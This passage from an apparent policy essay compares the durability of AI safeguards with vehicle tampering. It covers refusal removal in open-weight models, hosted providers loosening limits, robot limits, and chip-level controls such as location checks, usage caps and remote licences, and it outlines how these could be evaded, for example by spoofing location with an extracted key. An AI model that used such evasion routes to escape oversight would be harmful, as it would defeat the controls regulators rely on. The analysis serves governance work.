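The biggest difference is that a tampered model can spread, whereas altering a truck changes only that truck. The software that disabled emissions controls on American pickups could in principle have spread freely, but sellers usually tied each copy to one vehicle. People who alter open-weight models often give them away. Casper and colleagues add that an open-weight model often passes through many rounds of alteration and sharing, sometimes in several countries, which makes it hard to tell who is responsible for the result. A robot's software can spread in the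 same way, but every copy needs a robot to run on.

Physical possession also matters. Truck owners can modify their trucks directly, and people who download a model can modify their copy, but a user who wants to remove a hosted model's limit can only send the model requests.

Misuse of a vehicle is often visible from outside, because a speeding truck passes cameras and a dirty one leaves a plume. Misuse of a model on a home computer is not visible in this way. The nearest equivalent to a roadside exhaust reading is a measurement of a data centre's electricity and network use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software using such data recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody had systematically tested it on operators who were trying to hide. Training the language model BLOOM drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, but removing a model's refusals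 can take a few minutes on one computer, which no electricity meter would reveal.

A government that wants to limit trucks deals with only a few large manufacturers. AI chips are similar, since fewer than two dozen factories could make the most advanced kinds in 2023, according to Ansari. Models have many more potential makers, because anyone who fine-tunes one and uploads the result is in some sense a manufacturer.

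Finally, users can escape a limit by switching to an older or foreign product. A haulier who kept a truck with a mechanically controlled engine to avoid the limiter eventually had to scrap it, and customs officers can stop a container of illegal e-bikes. A downloaded model doesn't wear out or pass through a port. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best hosted ones. If so, a user who leaves a hosted model to escape its safeguards can switch to one that is at most a year behind.

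### Gradual harm and one-copy harm

The harm from altered trucks grows with their number. If each does the same damage, cutting the tampering rate from 20% to 2% removes 90% of the harm, and the remaining altered trucks are a minor concern.

The arithmetic changes if one tampered copy is enough. Suppose that each of N owners has a chance q of removing the limit and releasing the result, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does so is (1 − q)^N, so the chance that the limit fails for everyone is

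1 − (1 − q)^N

| Chance per owner (q) | Gradual harm, compared with 20% | One-copy failure, 100 owners | One-copy failure, 10,000 owners | One-copy failure, 1 million owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | Almost certain | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 2% | 10% | 87% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.1% | 10% | Almost certain |

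If a single owner's success counts as failure, the fall from 20% to 2% does not prevent failure among a million owners. Keeping the chance of failure to 10% would require each owner's chance of success to be below about one in nine million.

The formula makes failure look more certain than it is, because owners' attempts are not independent. A safeguard that blocks the best available method blocks everyone who uses it. N should also count only people with the skill and the wish to try. If 50 groups a year try to break a limit and each has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds within the year is 64%. A better safeguard that cuts each group's chance to 0.2% lowers this to about 10% and raises the average wait for the first success from one year to ten. The limit still fails eventually, but other defences have, on average, nine more years to improve.

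Whether one copy gives everybody access is a separate question from whether one misuse is enough for a disaster. A single altered model can make fake nude pictures for any number of people, but each picture harms the person it depicts, so total harm grows with use. Fraud works much the same way. Making these tools harder to find or slower to use should therefore reduce the damage, even if it stops nobody who is determined. The spread of copies still matters because, according to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

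Help with weapons that could kill thousands of people is closer to the one-copy case, but a model supplies only information. Someone misusing it also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and enough time to work unnoticed. Suppose 1,000 people with bad intentions obtain an altered model, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the other steps. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. Controls on laboratory supplies that halve each person's chance would nearly halve the overall chance, whether or not the model's limits hold.

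Attacks on computers have fewer such obstacles. They need no special materials, and the model can supply much of the skill. A program that spreads by itself can also do far more damage than one altered machine usually does, though the harm depends on how fast defenders repair the flaw it uses. An altered robot can injure only the people near it, so the harm is gradual, as with the truck.

### Hosted models

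A hosted model's limits should hold up against users longer than a truck's, because the provider controls who can change them. But the provider may gain by loosening them, since customers dislike refusals, particularly mistaken ones, and can switch to a less strict competitor.

In the inequality for tampering, the provider's cost of removal is close to zero because it only has to change its own software. The only deterrents left are the chance of being caught, the fine and any loss of reputation. Suppose a provider has yearly sales of €1 billion and loses €20 million in yearly profit because a strict safeguard drives customers away. The maximum fine under the EU's nudification ban, 7% of turnover, would be €70 million. Leaving reputation aside, breaking the rule is profitable unless the chance of a fine in any year exceeds about 29%. If regulators usually imposed a fifth of the maximum, €14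 million, breaking the rule would be profitable even if they caught the provider every year.

These figures are invented, but real companies have behaved consistently with them. DJI dropped its no-fly zones when it no longer saw a need for them, and most of the popular image-editing tools hosted on Hugging Face edited a picture of a woman to remove her clothes when asked.

Hosted AI models are easier for regulators to check than vehicles on the road, because anyone with an account can test them. This makes outcome checks cheap, and the chance of catching violations could be high. Outside testing has already led OpenAI to withdraw one version of GPT-4o. Testers need to use ordinary accounts and requests that the provider cannot predict, or they could be fooled as Volkswagen's examiners were. Publishing each company's results would also help, because strict providers would get some public credit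 in return for the customers they lose.

A mandated limit on a hosted model is probably as durable as the outside testing that backs it, and without that testing it is close to voluntary.

### Open-weight models

The argument that limits on open weights are futile follows from the one-copy calculation. Qi and colleagues give it its best support, though they do not go that far themselves. They separate average-case safety (whether an ordinary user might remove a safeguard by accident) from worst-case security (whether any adversary can remove it). Where misuse could cause critical harm, they argue, failing to stop adversaries amounts to failing to prevent the harm. A defence may make removal harder for the average adversary and still leave the worst case as bad as before. If 99 of 100 adversaries give up and the last one uploads an altered model, the other 99 can download it.

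Casper and colleagues think developers should still try to make tampering laborious. This makes sense for gradual harms, because many people who would type a request into a website will not install a model at home.

Safeguards in an open-weight model can reduce casual and accidental misuse, so they are not futile. But they only delay harms that one capable person could cause, and the tests so far suggest that the delay is short.

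A developer can do more before release than afterwards. Casper and colleagues recommend filtering the training data and deploying the model in stages. In a staged deployment, the developer first offers partial access, watches for unexpected uses and changes its plans before publishing the weights. The model is in effect hosted during that stage, so the developer can still withdraw it. Much like type approval for a vehicle, this check comes at the last point when its results can affect what is released.

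The strongest objection to going further and restricting open weights altogether is that people outside the large companies would lose a way to study, adapt and test models. Casper and colleagues point to the release of DeepSeek R1, which allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best then available. They also value openness because it spreads power among more people. Providers of hosted models could give researchers special access instead, but they would then choose who examines their models. The objection is strong for ordinary models, but it would be weaker for a model that could give a beginner most of what is needed for a mass killing, because its release cannot be reversed.

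A mandated refusal in an open-weight model is currently likely to be less durable than any of the vehicle limits, because removing it costs less, copying the model is free, and users face no equivalent of a roadside inspection.

### Robots that need the maker's servers

A robot that gets its instructions from the maker's computers combines a hosted model with a physical machine. The maker can compare what the robot does with what it should do, and refuse to serve a robot that has been altered, as Tesla did with cars that used an unapproved module. The owner cannot avoid this by disconnecting the robot, because it would stop working. Of the four cases, this one protects the limit best against owners.

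The maker itself could still loosen the limit, and the connection adds a danger that trucks don't have. If owners tamper with 2% of a fleet of 10,000 robots, one by one, 200 robots become unsafe. One bad update, or one intruder with access to the update system, could make all 10,000 unsafe on the same day. A connection can therefore turn a gradual harm into something closer to a one-copy harm. An independent limit inside each robot, which updates cannot change, would prevent that.

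Lost connections would also stop robots whose owners had done nothing wrong, and similar false alarms turned truckers and farmers against the power cuts on diesel engines. A maker could let each robot work offline for, say, a week before it slows down. That would spare most honest owners but would also give a tamperer a week without supervision.

### Robots that run alone

The vehicle and factory records apply most directly to a robot that carries its own software and never contacts its maker. The owner possesses the machine, may profit from removing the limit, and must alter each robot separately even if the software is free.

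Tampering rates in those records range from well under 1% of trucks in some European inspections to an estimated 27% of machines in German factories, and the owner's gain explains much of the difference. Suppose a warehouse robot does work worth €60,000 a year, and slowing down near people costs 5% of that. Removing the limit would then be worth €3,000 a year, several times what Dutch companies charged to alter a van. Such a limit would probably fare more like the guard on a factory machine than a truck's speed limiter. The gain from tampering would be smaller if the robot slowed down only when someone was in danger.

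Whether anyone notices that a robot's limit has been removed depends on where the robot works. An officer can time a delivery robot on the pavement, but only employees and occasional inspectors see a warehouse robot. An outcome check is possible in both places because speed and force can be measured.

A designer can also make the limit physical. A robot arm with a small motor cannot exert a dangerous force, whatever software it runs. This is like leaving a subject out of a model's training data, and it has the same drawback of preventing legitimate uses, in this case heavy work. That may be a good trade for a light household robot.

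### Putting limits in AI chips

Because nobody can recall a released model, some researchers would put the limit in the chips that large models need. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, accepts that physical control of data centres is simpler. But economic and strategic pressures often put powerful chips in places with little oversight, where people can steal them or use them without permission. A limit inside the chip would travel with it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that governments could use such chips to make verifiable promises, for example about how much computing went into training a model.

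The simplest proposal is a location check. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that is supposed to be in Singapore should answer a server there within a few milliseconds. If somebody has moved it to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, the round trip takes at least 25 milliseconds. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem further away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

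A location check limits what a chip can do only if the chip stops working when it fails the check, a design researchers call region locking.

A usage cap counts a chip's calculations and stops the chip at a set total. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and software can access them. Petrie's design instead spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with its own allowance that runs down with use. According to Ansari, an H100 could fit 10,000 blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, which would use about 0.5% of the chip's 80 billion transistors.

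A remote licence replaces the total with an expiry date, after which the chip needs a new signed permission to keep working. In one version that Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance, so a one-month job would take more than eight years. The authority can refuse to renew a smuggled chip's licence without finding the chip.

These limits restrict how much computing someone does and where, and in their simple forms they apply regardless of its purpose. They could hinder an unauthorised company from training a very large model, but they would not affect the altered models that already run on ordinary laptops. They therefore complement safeguards in models and cannot replace them.

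Limits built into chips would also take years to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop usage meters and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. Counting from April 2026, the chips would be widespread in late 2031 at the earliest. Progress in training methods may make some proposals ineffective before then. One proposal would restrict the connections between chips so that nobody can combine thousands of them, but start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections between continents.

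### What the law required in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, no American law required AI chips to have a location check, a usage cap or a remote licence, but Congress was close to requiring some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, was one of three bills that supporters wanted to attach to the annual defence bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three with support from both parties, according to a July report republished by the Office of Senator Banks as *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed before adding the bills, though Congress still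 had to pass the whole package.

| Measure | What it would do or does | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require tracking of advanced AI chips sent abroad | Bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines | Bill |
| Commerce Department rule on remote access | Require a licence for data centres abroad that supply significant computing to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
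| Nvidia's location tool | Show where rented chips are | Company rule for some customers |

The Chip Security Act may be weaker than its name suggests. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains that facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips could each satisfy the draft, and only the last has to involve the chip. The bill would also require chipmakers to report possible diversion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version as introduced went further by requiring built-in location verification and a study of tamper protection, after which the Commerce Department could have required further security features.

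The rule already in force applies to hosting. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not lawfully import. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said it wanted to stop such remote arrangements from getting around existing restrictions. Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026) reports that data centres abroad now need a licence if they supply more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, and that those already above that amount have until 17 February 2027 to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned customers.

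Without waiting for Congress, Nvidia announced on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its location software (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The software covers more than 100,000 chips and supplies records for government audits. It infers location from server data and signal delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Until Congress passes a law, Nvidia can drop the requirement as freely as DJI dropped its no-fly zones. Nvidia also earns money from the chips it tracks, so it has the same conflict of interest as the provider of a hosted model.

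### How hard the chips would have to be to alter

The main technical objection, from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), is that checks inside chips face "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges". Intel had earlier built a protected area into its processors to keep secrets from the computer's own operator, and researchers broke into it repeatedly.

How strong a limit must be depends on who is trying to remove it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that licences added to existing chips through a software update are very unlikely to withstand an attack by a government. It is also unclear whether current chips protect their secret keys against physical attack. Someone who extracted a chip's key could have an ordinary computer in Singapore answer location checks while the chip worked in Shanghai.

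Ansari replies that the chips need to be tamper-evident, not tamper-proof. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals that show when somebody has opened a container but are not meant to keep anyone out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) limits this approach to cases where inspectors can examine the chips and misuse does not have to be stopped immediately. A smuggled chip fails the first condition because inspectors do not know where it is, although the authorities would at least know it was missing because it was not reporting. The alternative for such chips is an enclosure that disables the chip when somebody opens it.

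Limits on chips have one advantage over limits on models. Training a very large model takes thousands of chips, so one altered chip is nearly useless, and the harm grows with the number altered. If opening a chip takes ten hours of skilled work, opening a cluster of 10,000 would take 100,000 hours, or more than 50 people working for a year. As with trucks, cutting tampering from 20% to 2% would then be a real achievement. That holds only if each chip needs separate work. A flaw in shared software, or one stolen signing key, could remove the limit from all 10,000 at once. Petrie makes a related argument for building the limit into the chip's circuits, which is that a limit in software may have a single point of failure.

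*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that AI chips last only about three years, which limits the damage from a broken protection. But a model trained on unlocked chips can last indefinitely.

### Objections to chip mandates

The chip industry doubted that tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, replied in November that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could do it. According to Newsroom America, they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment. Two and a half weeks later the company made its own tracking compulsory for some customers, which makes Foster's account easier to believe but does not show that tracking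 would work against a determined smuggler.

A second objection is commercial. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wants the defence bill passed without provisions that would harm the American AI chip industry. Buyers who distrust a tracker may well prefer a foreign chip. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that the industry would gain because location checks would let the government approve more exports. Without them, it says, the government must choose between strict export limits, which send buyers to Chinese suppliers, and looser ones, which help smugglers. This argument is plausible for a check that only reports a location, but a buyer has much more to fear from a chip that a foreign government can switch off.

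Ansari considers that fear the main obstacle to remote licences, because whoever can refuse them gains power over other countries. One proposed answer is to require the consent of several governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares shared control to distributing a veto. If five governments must all agree and each independently refuses 2% of renewals, nearly one renewal in ten fails. If three of the five are enough, fewer than one in 10,000 fails, but a country may then lose its chips despite objecting. Neither rule protects the system from a thief who obtains the signing keys, so a mandate meant to improve security would create a new target for attackers.

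Locks that protect a limit can also obstruct ordinary repairs to chips and robots. An enclosure that disables a chip when a smuggler opens it will also disable it when a technician does, and a robot that accepts only coded parts can leave its owner dependent on the maker for a new sensor. American diesel policy partly addresses this problem by letting owners get the tools to diagnose and repair an engine while the maker keeps the program's code. A similar policy for robots would let an independent workshop replace and test a sensor without being able to raise the robot's permitted speed. Makers also use security as an excuse to keep repair work for themselves, so a regulator would have to decide which locks are needed to enforce the limit.
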